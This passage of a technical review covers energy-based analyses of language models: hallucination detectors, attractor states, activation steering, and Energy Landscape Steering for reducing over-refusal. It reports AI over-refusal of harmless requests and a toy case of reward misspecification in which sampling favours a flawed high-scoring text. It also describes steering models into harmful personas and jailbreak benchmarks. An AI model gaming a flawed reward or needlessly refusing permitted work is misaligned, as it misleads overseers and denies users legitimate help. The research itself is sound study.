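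With a poor twist, the method can need an impractical number of texts. If good texts are rare, nearly all the partial texts get negligible weights and the program ends up copying the few others, a failure that *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calls weight degeneracy. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) avoids training a twist by estimating it during generation, which takes more computation per text. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves accuracy guarantees for methods of this type under certain conditions, and also proves a fundamental limit on all of them.

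Better sampling does not help if the reward is wrong. Suppose that good texts have a total probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. One bad text has a probability of 0.001, but a scoring flaw gives it a reward of 1.5. All other texts have a reward of 0. At b = 0.5, exact sampling returns a good text 45% of the time and the bad one 1% of the time. At b = 0.1, it returns the bad text 60% of the time. An approximate sampler might do less harm by never finding the bad text.

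## Predictions drawn from energies, and how they have fared

Researchers have used energies to predict which words slow readers down, which answers are false, and where a model ends up when it repeatedly processes its own output. A successful prediction is better evidence if the researchers fixed the definition of the energy before seeing the results, the prediction could have failed, and it beat a simpler measure such as log-probability.

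### Reading difficulty

NRGPT, the text generator that applies one block repeatedly, gives every token an energy at each of its six steps. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* tests whether people read more slowly where this energy is high. The standard predictor is surprisal, the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it. A word's surprisal is also the amount it adds to the sequence energy, so the study compares an energy over token states with one over texts.

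The reading times come from three datasets. In two of them, readers pressed a key to reveal each word, and in the third a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers first predicted the times from word length, frequency and position, then added surprisal, energy or both. The table shows how much each addition raised the log-likelihood. An asterisk means that higher energy went with faster reading, the opposite of the prediction.

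| Added predictor | Natural Stories, key presses (704,000 times) | UCL, key presses (218,000) | UCL, eye tracking (37,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 552 | 1 (not significant) | 155 |
| Energy at step 5 | 203 | 28 | 8 |
| Energy at step 6 | 6* | 5* | 386 |
| Surprisal and energy at step 5 | 687 | 28 | 166 |
| Surprisal and energy at step 6 | 557* | 5* | 487 |

Energy therefore carries information about reading times that surprisal misses. But the useful step differs between datasets, and the theory does not determine which one to use. The researchers chose the last two steps because the energy in their example sentences levelled off at step 5 and then jumped at step 6. This choice did not depend on the reading times, but testing two steps gave them two chances to find a gain on each dataset. The large gain on eye tracking also depends on how long the model was trained. In a copy trained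 for a fifth as long, the gain on that dataset was only 48 for energy at step 6, compared with 321 for surprisal.

A second experiment used 24 pairs of sentences with relative clauses, such as "the nurse that thanked the driver" and "the nurse that the driver thanked". Earlier studies had found that people read the second type more slowly, both at the start of the inner noun phrase ("the driver") and at the verb ("thanked"). Surprisal differs between the two types only at the noun phrase, while attention entropy, which measures how widely attention spreads, differs only at the verb. Energy at step 5 was higher for the second type at both places, by 16.7 units at the noun phrase (t = 4.7) and 55 at the verb (t = 15.3). Energy at step 6 did not differ significantly at either place.

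For a single head, the attention energy is the free energy of the softmax weights, which is the negative of the expected score (the average score, weighted by attention) minus the temperature times the entropy. At a temperature of 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give −1.58 − 0.83 = −2.41. The energy therefore falls when attention spreads out, although more spread should mean harder reading, so the entropy term does not explain why energy predicts reading times. At the verb, nearly all the rise in energy came from a drop of 50.6 in the expected score, which means that the available keys matched the query poorly. The expected score is easy to compute in any transformer, so if it predicts reading times equally well in ordinary models, researchers can use it without an energy function.

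*When Context Misleads* (2026) computes an attention energy from two ordinary models, both Dutch versions of GPT-2, on short texts containing the Dutch word for "again". The energy differed between types of text, especially in the later layers. The paper interprets low energy as a likely sign that the model can distinguish the event "again" refers back to from a distractor. Because this interpretation came after the difference was observed, it is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of the difference's direction would have been.

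### Energies that flag false answers

Other researchers use energies to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They usually measure success by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher energy than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%.

A common probability-based detector, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups' probabilities. If all the answers agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

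Their alternative defines a token's energy as minus its logit, the token's score before softmax. They average this energy over the tokens of each answer, add up the averages within a group and divide by the total number of sampled answers. For example, if four of five answers say "Paris" with an average logit of 20, the group has an energy of −16. If the fifth says "Lyon" with an average logit of 18, its group has an energy of −3.6. The score depends on both how often an answer appears and how large its logits are.

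On two question-answering datasets, this raised the AUROC from 71.6% to 76.1% and from 69.6% to 74.8% with Qwen3-8B, and by 2.8 and 5.9 points with Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. When all the sampled answers agreed, semantic energy scored between 58.9% and 66.7%, while semantic entropy scored 50% because it gives every such question the same value. Ma and colleagues used only semantic entropy as a baseline. The average log-probability of an answer would have been a fairer comparison, because it also varies in these cases.

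Logits also lack a natural zero. Logits of 5 and 3 give two tokens probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 25 and 23, but the energy of the first token changes from −5 to −25. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, and attribute their energy-like behaviour to how networks are initialised and regularised.

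Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare logits from two consecutive steps. When the model adds token v to the text s, they take the logit of v and subtract the log-sum-exp of all the logits at the next step. They argue that both numbers represent the energy of the text including v, so the difference, which they call spilled energy, should be zero. They also argue that a large value indicates an error.

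In the correspondence of Blondel and colleagues, the first number is q(s, v) and the second is V(sv), so the spilled energy is r(s, v), the reward for a single token, which need not be zero. Shifting the logits at each step so that their log-sum-exp equals the log-probability of the text so far makes the spill zero for true and false answers alike, without changing any probability. As Minut and colleagues note, training does not constrain the two numbers to match. If spilled energy detects errors, that is because of how training happens to set the level of the logits, and it does not follow from the theory.

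It detects some errors. The table shows AUROC averaged over nine benchmarks. The probes are small classifiers trained to recognise errors, and their scores are averaged over nine training datasets.

| Score | Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 51.3 | 55.9 |
| Logit of the answer | 54.6 | 63.4 |
| Trained probes | 64.2 | 65.6 |
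| Spilled energy | 73.2 | 77.5 |

Spilled energy's advantage over probes comes from tests on data the probes were not trained on. When Minut and colleagues trained and tested a Llama probe on the same dataset, it averaged about 86 and beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks, by 17 to 48 points. Spilled energy was also close to guessing on some tasks, scoring 47.7 on film reviews and 55.1 on Winogrande, a common-sense test. It works best when applied only to the exact words that contain the answer, because punctuation and the first words of sentences cause false alarms. Finding the answer words often requires a second model. The comparison, like the one for semantic energy, leaves out the log-probability of the answer.

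*HalluField* (2025) also finds that its energy and entropy measures are higher in hallucinated responses, but how well they separate true responses from false ones depends on the sampling temperature. *HalluSAE* (2026) defines a potential energy over sparse features, which are directions in the hidden states that each tend to represent one concept. In hallucinated answers, this energy rises from early to late layers, mostly because of a few highly active features.

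An energy function can also describe a pattern of errors without describing how the model makes them. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) examines long repetitive tasks, in which accuracy typically collapses between 10 and 300 items. Its energy function combines a prompt term, which favours correct items, with random interactions between errors at different positions. The interactions grow faster with length than the prompt term and eventually outweigh it. The paper states that this energy covers only the joint distribution of errors and "makes no statement about the generation dynamics".

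### Paraphrases that alternate

*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined where texts settle when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Eight models paraphrased 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

The models tended to alternate between two versions instead of moving through the many possible paraphrases. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that stopped changing would also score highly, but comparisons of all the rounds showed two distinct clusters, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds.

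The cycle persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts at random or alternated between four models. They suggested that it arises because paraphrasing is reversible, since a text is always a valid paraphrase of its own paraphrase. They therefore predicted similar cycles in other reversible tasks. The prediction held for polishing, clarifying, changing from informal to formal style, and translating back and forth, which all scored between 0.65 and 0.87. These results are good evidence of an attractor, but neither the prediction nor the test required an energy function.

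Like any cycle, this one rules out an energy that falls at every round, but it is compatible with a weaker kind of energy. As the rounds went on, recovering the previous text from the next became almost as easy as generating the next from the previous. If text A leads to text B as often as B leads to A, this matches a noisy process on a landscape where both texts have the same energy.

### Detailed balance

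Whether such a landscape exists depends on the rates of moving between states. Let P(g|f) be the probability that state g follows state f, and let π(f) be the long-run fraction of time spent in f. The process satisfies detailed balance if

π(f)P(g|f) = π(g)P(f|g)

for every pair of states, so that moves from f to g are as frequent as moves back. If all these numbers are positive, the function V(f) = −log π(f) then satisfies

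log[P(g|f)/P(f|g)] = V(f) − V(g).

V is called a potential and serves as an energy at β = 1. The process can move uphill, but it moves downhill more readily.

Suppose that a process has three states, A, B and C, with these probabilities of moving at each step (otherwise it stays put):

| Move | Probability | Reverse move | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.2 | B to A | 0.4 |
| B to C | 0.2 | C to B | 0.4 |
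| C to A | 0.4 | A to C | 0.1 |

The probability of going from A to B to C and back to A in three moves is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.016. In the other direction it is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.4, also 0.016. A potential therefore exists, with V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0.69 and V(C) = 1.39.

Now suppose that each state moves to the next one round the loop with probability 0.6 and to the previous one with probability 0.2. A full loop forward has probability 0.216, and a full loop backward has probability 0.008. A potential would have to fall by log 3, or about 1.10, at each of the three forward moves and still return to its starting value, so none exists. The process still spends a third of its time in each state, so −log π is well defined, but it is flat and doesn't show the rotation. With more states, a potential exists only if every loop is equally probable in both directions.

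*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to language models. In one task, the model receives a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and has to produce another such word, which becomes the next state. GPT-5 Nano produced 645 valid words in about 20,000 attempts. In 140 sets of three words, it moved between every pair in both directions. The two directions round each of these loops were equally likely, within sampling error. A second agent, which proposes formulas to fit a dataset, passed the same test on 620 loops.

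Song and colleagues also fitted a potential to all the recorded moves, choosing values that penalise uphill moves. They measured the correlation between differences in this potential and the log ratios of forward to reverse rates. They compared the result with a lower control, which sends each move to a random state, and an upper control, which simulates a process with exact detailed balance.

| Task | Correlation | Lower control | Upper control |
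|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing formulas | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words that add up to 100 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words that start with S | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random number strings, GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| Random number strings, Qwen2.5 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The states in the random-string tasks have no meaning for the model. The GPT-5 Nano version also failed the loop test, which shows that the test can give a negative result. The other tasks come closer to detailed balance, but none reaches the upper control.

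The loop test is the stronger evidence because it doesn't use the fitted potential, but it can include only pairs of states with moves in both directions. In the task with words that add up to 100, 329 pairs had more than one move each way, while 8,805 had moves in one direction only. Strongly one-way moves, the kind most likely to break detailed balance, tend to fall into the second group. Song and colleagues found that the pairs in this group were mostly compatible with the potential, but most had only one recorded move.

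A simpler explanation could also account for the result: the model may ignore the word it receives and choose each answer g with a fixed probability π(g). Moves from f to g would then have frequency π(f)π(g), the same as moves from g to f, so detailed balance would hold exactly. The lower control does not rule this out, because it redraws the answers uniformly and so removes any preference for common ones. In the GPT-5 Nano word task, the fitted potential also has a correlation of 0.97 with minus the log of each word's estimated long-run frequency, after averaging similar words together. A better baseline would keep the overall frequency of each answer but remove its dependence on the previous answer.

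Song and colleagues suggest that models may implicitly learn potentials instead of sets of rules. Finding detailed balance in a model's outputs can't show which it has learned, because a program that follows the rule "draw from this list" also satisfies detailed balance.

The same study found a clear attractor, but it does not test whether a potential describes the moves between words. Starting from 100 different words, 89 ten-step chains with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 99 with Gemini 2.5 Flash reached "ATTITUDE". In the main experiment with Claude, the only moves recorded in both directions were between "ATTITUDE" and three other words. These links form no loop, so a potential would fit them whatever their rates.

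Song and colleagues also searched for an explicit formula that assigns a potential to each expression in the formula task. With the best one, which has 49 parameters, 70% of the common moves lowered the potential and 26% raised it. Expressions with low potential did not necessarily fit the data better, so this potential describes what the agent tends to write next rather than the quality of its answers.

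Their theory also predicts that requiring sampled moves to agree has much the same effect as lowering the temperature, which could be useful for control. The agent samples several candidates and moves only if at least n of them agree, where n is more than half the number sampled. When individual moves are unlikely, this raises the ratio of forward to reverse rates to about the power n. With n = 5, a preference of 2 to 1 becomes about 32 to 1. They checked the approximation numerically, but testing whether n can be used to control an agent would require running one with different values of n.

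### Conversations that drift to one theme

When two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 talked to each other without a task, their conversations tended to drift to the same theme. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, one person who read the transcripts says the copies turned almost immediately to consciousness and philosophy, then to spirals of gratitude, and ended in something like spiritual bliss. According to *The Bliss Attractor*, 90–100% of the conversations went through similar phases.

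Anthropic's system card for the model, published in May 2025 and quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, calls this a "remarkably strong and unexpected attractor state" that emerged without intentional training. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions also reached this state within 50 turns. The drift can therefore occur even when the model has been given something to do.

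In later tests, the destination depended on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises experiments from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), performativity for Opus 4.6 (about 46%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%). The figure for Opus 4 is not directly comparable with the earlier 90–100%, which counts conversations that passed through a series of phases.

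Another 2026 follow-up, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, ran models from several companies for 30 turns from five open-ended prompts. Each model reached roughly the same end state from all five prompts, and the end states differed between models. But the prompts were all similar invitations to talk freely, so they test only a small part of any basin. In a comment, a reader questions one of the end states because the model had begun a reply with a label that normally marks the user's turn, so it may have been confused by the chat format.

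The drift can be explained without an energy. In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander attributes it to a small bias that repetition amplifies, as when an image generator repeatedly copies its own picture and ends with a caricature. Suppose an ordinary conversation has a 5% chance of becoming spiritual at each turn, and a spiritual one has a 0.5% chance of turning back. If every conversation starts out ordinary, about 86% will be spiritual after 50 turns.

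With only these two labels, a potential exists automatically, because there is no loop that could violate detailed balance. A test of detailed balance would need at least three topics, such as philosophy, gratitude and bliss, and enough transitions in every direction to compare the two ways around the loop. It would also have to check that the next topic depends mainly on the current one, because the models condition on the whole growing transcript.

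Testing for a basin is easier. Researchers could interrupt conversations at different points with an unrelated question, vary how long the interruption lasts, and count how many conversations return to the old theme. (Dose-response curves in steering research apply the same idea to hidden states.) A high rate of return would help predict where a conversation will go, whether or not the conversation has a potential.

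## Steering by changing an energy

The simplest way to steer a language model is to add a fixed vector to its hidden states. This is equivalent to descending an energy that is linear in the hidden state, but the energy adds no information beyond the vector itself. A more complex energy is worth using only if it steers better, for example by pushing different states in different directions.

### Fixed and state-dependent pushes

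Let v be a steering vector, and give each hidden state h the energy E(h) = −v·h. The gradient is −v everywhere, so a descent step of size c gives

h′ = h + cv,

which is steering with strength c. In two dimensions, let v = (2, 1), so the energy is −2x − y. With c = 0.5, every state moves by (1, 0.5). The state (0, 0) moves to (1, 0.5) and the state (3, −1) moves to (4, −0.5), and the energy falls by 2.5 both times.

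A curved energy pushes different states differently. For example, E(h) = ½|h − t|² has its minimum at t = (2, 1), and its downhill direction is t − h. At (0, 0) this is (2, 1), the same as the steering vector, but at (3, −1) it is (−1, 2), and a state already at (2, 1) doesn't move. With a step size of 0.5, (0, 0) again moves to (1, 0.5), but (3, −1) now moves to (2.5, 0).

The linear energy has no minimum, so it doesn't determine how far to push. Without using energies, *FineSteer* (2026) makes a similar distinction between one global steering vector and a function that computes a push from each query's activation. That function is more general than a curved energy because it need not be the gradient of any energy.

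According to Subramani's *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), "steering vector" originally meant a vector that makes a model write one exact sentence. The search for this vector maximised the sentence's log-probability, so it was a descent on the sequence energy. Today the term usually means a vector for a general behaviour. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) compares two common ways to find one: the difference of means (the subtraction of averages described earlier) and a linear probe. The probe uses a weighted sum of a state's entries to classify whether the state has the behaviour, and the weights serve as the steering vector.

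In one case, the difference of means is exactly the right direction. Suppose that the states with the behaviour form a round Gaussian cloud centred on g, and those without it form a cloud of the same width σ centred on b. The log of the ratio of the two densities at h is

(|h − b|² − |h − g|²)/2σ² = (g − b)·h/σ² + constant,

because the |h|² terms cancel. Minus this log ratio is a linear energy, and its downhill direction is g − b. If the clouds differ in width or shape, or if each group consists of several clouds, the log ratio is generally curved and a fixed vector is no longer the best push everywhere.

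An ordinary logistic probe falls between the two cases, because the strength of its push depends on the state but the direction does not. It estimates the probability of the behaviour as p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·h − b)), where b is now a constant. If the energy is −log p, the downhill push is (1 − p)w. A state with p = 0.1 gets a push of 0.9w, and one with p = 0.99 gets only 0.01w.

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steers Llama-3.3-70B with the weights of a logistic probe at layer 48. Before training the probe, the method standardises the activations, rescaling each coordinate to the same spread. This changes which direction is steepest downhill, because steepness depends on how one measures distance. For example, if two coordinates have spreads of 1 and 10, and the probe weights them equally after standardising, the gradient in the original coordinates points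 along (1, 0.1). A gradient step taken in the standardised coordinates and converted back points along (1, 10), which is 79 degrees away.

### How behaviour responds to strength

Early experiments showed that the effect of steering does not grow linearly with its strength. In one of Subramani's examples, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but "bland" became "tasty" at 1.5. Steering in the opposite direction eventually turned "the taste is excellent!" into "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

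*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of the response to steering strength in a simplified model. Each context has its own hidden state, a single matrix turns that state into token scores, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. The steering vector is a difference of means.

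Because the matrix is linear, steering adds c times a fixed number M(z) to the score of each token z. Up to a constant shared by all tokens, M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average in contexts without it. The steered probability is therefore

p_c(z) = p(z) exp(cM(z)) / Z.

This is the tilted distribution used earlier for whole texts, with M(z) as the reward.

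As c increases, log p_c(z) changes at a rate equal to M(z) minus the current average of M over all tokens. Steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising. A typical token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses probability once the average exceeds its M, so its probability curve has a bump. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

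Suppose the target concept is joy. The next word is "ecstatic" (M = 3) with probability 0.01, "happy" (M = 2) with probability 0.09, or some other word (M = 0) with probability 0.90.

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | Either joyful word | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 4.14 |
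| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 6.71 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "happy" rises and then falls. The probability of the whole concept follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off near 1. By the time it levels off, the model outputs almost nothing but "ecstatic".

Cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, rises as c moves away from zero in either direction. For small c the rise is about ½c² times the variance of M, so the curve is U-shaped. This prediction is less distinctive than the other two because a perfectly trained model is at the minimum of its cross-entropy, so almost any small change produces a U-shape.

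In a real transformer, the cross-entropy eventually levels off as steering gets stronger. The added vector becomes much larger than the original hidden state, and normalisation then removes its length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the token scores approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt.

They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as evil, joy and mathematics. The bumps appeared across models and concepts. The U-shape and the levelling-off, which they measured on a million tokens of web text, did too. They measured concept probability by sampling 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength and having another model judge whether the concept was present. Most of the concept probability curves were sigmoids. In the exceptions, punctuation sometimes became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.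 The tokens that dominated at high strength generally had extreme values of M only when the last layer was steered. This fits the theory's assumption that a single matrix separates the steered state from the output.

The position of each bump depends on the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which output starts to degenerate, then choosing a lower one that makes the concept appear as often as possible while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit. The theory narrows the search for a good strength, but the search is still necessary.

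### Adding steering to evidence in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, predict how examples and steering combine. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether they would say certain statements, such as ones typical of a narcissist or a psychopath. Each prompt began with up to 128 examples of questions answered in that persona. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona, their formula is

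log[p/(1 − p)] = ac + b + γNᵏ,

where c is the steering strength and N the number of examples. The constant b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, a measures the effect of the steering vector, and γ measures the effect of the examples. The exponent k is below 1 because each additional example counts for less than the one before.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian reasoning, where steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples serve as evidence. At β = 1, the log-odds can also be read as the difference in energy between the two answers, with steering acting like a bias in a Boltzmann machine. This energy covers only the two possible answers, not the hidden states that lead to them.

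Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = (−(ac + b)/γ)^(1/k).

For example, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach the threshold. A steering strength of 1 reduces this to about 7, and a strength of −1 raises it to about 28. Near the threshold, small changes in strength have a large effect on the probability of the persona's answer. With 7 examples, this probability is 0.12 without steering, 0.49 at a strength of 1 and 0.88 at a strength of 2.

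Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each of five personas and predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover point N*. The correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, although this model needed far fewer examples to adopt a persona. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation for the crossover point was lower, at 0.91. The formula also worked for a task that required learning swapped sentiment labels (0.96), and less well for traits the model already tended to express (0.87).

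These are good results for a formula with four constants, but many of the tests were interpolations. Between −1 and 1, the strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the fit usually included strengths close to the held-out one. The formula also predicts averages over many prompts, not individual responses.

It fails when the steering is too strong. It held for strengths between about −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, the model's answers drifted towards 50%, even after many examples. This matches Taimeskhanov and colleagues' finding that strong steering overrides the prompt. Some models, such as Phi-4-mini, did not respond clearly to steering.

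### Changing the energy of attention

Both results so far concern an external push. Researchers have also steered image generators using attention's own energy, which Ramsauer and colleagues derived.

Many image generators are diffusion models. Each time such a model removes some noise, guidance compares a normal prediction with a deliberately weaker one and moves further away from the weaker one:

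guided prediction = w × normal − (w − 1) × weaker,

with w above 1. In the most common version, the weaker prediction comes from the same model without the text prompt. Berrada Ifriqi, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models*, obtain it by changing the energy of attention instead. They multiply β by a factor τ in selected layers, which makes attention sharper or more diffuse than in training. They can also rescale the log-sum-exp term or take several descent steps per layer.

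The example with two stored patterns shows why this can help. With the query (0.8, 0.2), attention returns (0.917, 0.083) at β = 4 and (0.646, 0.354) at β = 1. With w = 1.2, the guided result is (0.971, 0.029), which is closer to the first pattern than either. (The actual method combines the predictions of the whole model, not of a single attention layer.)

Berrada Ifriqi and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image model with 1.9 billion parameters and found that it improved some measures and worsened others.

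| Measure | Standard guidance | Entropy rectifying guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Density (image quality) | 98.2 | 120.3 |
| VQAScore (match to the prompt) | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| Coverage (variety) | 71.1 | 73.2 |
| Recall (variety) | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| FID (distance from real images, lower is better) | 12.8 | 13.6 |

Both methods need two predictions per step. The new one also works without a prompt, where it reduced FID from 101.5 without guidance to 36.3.

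The gains do not seem to depend on the details of the energy landscape. Within the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, both raising and lowering the attention temperature improved most measures. Taking several descent steps per layer brought no significant gain. Another method, which replaces the attention matrix with the identity, also beat standard guidance on density and VQAScore. The simplest explanation is that guidance needs a second prediction that is worse in the right way, and the energy is a convenient way to get one.

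Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Cross Attention for Bayesian Context Update in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use the energy more directly. In cross-attention, positions in the image supply the queries, and words in the prompt supply the keys and values. Image generators often ignore part of a prompt, such as the second of two objects. Normally the vectors for the words stay fixed while the image changes. Park and colleagues move them as well, by gradient descent on

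−(1/β) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(β qⱼ·kᵢ) + log Σᵢ exp(½|kᵢ|²),

where kᵢ is the key of word i and qⱼ is the query of image position j. The first term is low when every word has a good match somewhere in the image. The second mainly restrains the longest keys, so that no single word dominates.

Suppose two image positions have the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), a word has the key (0.2, 0.6), and β = 1. The first term moves the key in the direction of a softmax-weighted average of the queries, (0.40, 0.60). Adding half of this average to the key gives (0.40, 0.90), so the key's scores with both positions rise and it receives more attention, especially from the second. This resembles the key term in the Energy Transformer.

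Because the energy differs from layer to layer, the method takes one step per layer and passes the updated words to the next. In 30 runs with one prompt, Park and colleagues found that the energy was lower than in the unmodified model at every layer and every step. This confirms that the update lowers the energy as intended, but lower energy is useful only if the images improve.

The images improved on several editing tasks. For turning cats into dogs, 93.7% of the results passed an automatic check, compared with 92.4% for the best earlier method, and they preserved the original's structure slightly better. For adding glasses to cats, the new method's pass rate was 81.1%, compared with 71.2%, but it changed the structure more. For turning horses into zebras, a simpler method scored higher (94.0% compared with 90.4%) but distorted the images about twice as much. For the original problem of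 neglected words, the evidence in the main experiments consists of example images.

Researchers have so far used attention energies in language models more for designing architectures than for steering. For example, Ren and colleagues replace the log-sum-exp energy with a sum of squared matches, which gives linear attention, a form that has no softmax and needs less compute. This changes the architecture, because a model has to be trained with the new layer.

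A closer counterpart would be to add a bias to the attention score of a chosen token in a trained model. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, adding 1 to the last score raises its weight from 0.09 to 0.21, exactly as the free energy of softmax predicts. But this free energy leaves out the value vectors, so it can't predict the effect on the text.

### Learning an energy for refusals

Jiang and colleagues developed Energy Landscape Steering (ELS) to stop language models from refusing harmless requests without making them comply with harmful ones. ELS steers the models with an energy that does not come from attention.

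The method starts by running the model on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from a medical safety dataset. A response counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Each hidden state counts as good if the response it came from suited the prompt, and bad otherwise.

A separate network for each layer of the language model then learns an energy from these states. Training compares one good state h⁺ with several bad states hᵢ⁻ and minimises the contrastive loss

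L = −log[exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) / (exp(−E(h⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(−E(hᵢ⁻)/τ))],

with a temperature τ of 0.1. The fraction is the Boltzmann probability of picking the good state from the group. Suppose that there is one bad state and that the good state has an energy of 0. If the bad state's energy is 0.1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it is 0.3, they are 0.95 and 0.05. Training therefore pushes the energies of good and bad states apart.

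Each network has four hidden layers and, for a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, about 12 million weights. Jiang and colleagues keep the networks that best separate good from bad states in validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B, they use 15 of the 32 layers. As the model writes each token, they take three descent steps at every chosen layer, with a step size η of 0.1. Steering increased the average time per prompt from 1.60 to 1.65 seconds.

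Jiang and colleagues also prove that a step lowers the energy if η is positive and below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature of the energy at that point. The proof ignores higher-order terms, so strictly it holds only for small steps. In the earlier bowl example, x² + 2y², λ is 4 and the limit is 0.5, which is why a step size of 0.1 worked and 0.6 overshot. A learned energy still requires tuning the steering strength. In practice, they chose η by grid search rather than from this bound, and the best settings varied widely, with Llama-2-7B needing 12 steps of 0.95 per token.

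### Results and rival methods

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. ORB-H contains harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so a higher compliance rate is better. JailbreakBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests, so a lower one is better. MATH measures whether steering damages the model's general ability.

| Method | ORB-H compliance | JailbreakBench compliance | HarmBench compliance | MATH accuracy |
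|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57.3% | 10.0% | 10.7% | 31.8% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 41.0% | 3.0% | 2.3% | 27.2% |
| CAST | 70.3% | 12.0% | 10.9% | 30.6% |
| Surgical | 76.6% | 11.0% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 77.3% | 11.0% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| AdaSteer | 81.1% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 27.8% |
| ELS | 82.6% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 31.6% |

Surgical removes a direction associated with refusal from the hidden states. CAST applies a steering vector only when the prompt meets a condition. AdaSteer adjusts its steering strength to each input, and AlphaSteer aims to leave the activations of harmless prompts almost unchanged. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer are mainly methods for making models refuse harmful requests, so this benchmark tests them outside their main use.

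ELS improves on no steering by about 67 of the 264 prompts in ORB-H, but it leads AdaSteer by only about four, which is well within the range of chance. On JailbreakBench, the two methods differ by three of the 100 prompts. ELS has a clearer advantage in avoiding side effects. AdaSteer complied with about 21 more of HarmBench's 512 harmful prompts than ELS did and solved 19 fewer of the 500 MATH problems.

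The results for other models are similar, though the gains are smaller for models that already complied more often. On ORB-H, compliance rose from 14.8% to 78.4% for Llama-2-7B, from 75.0% to 80.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 81.1% to 84.8% for Qwen3-14B. AlphaSteer was within a percentage point of ELS on both Qwen models. No tested model had more than 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method works on much larger ones.

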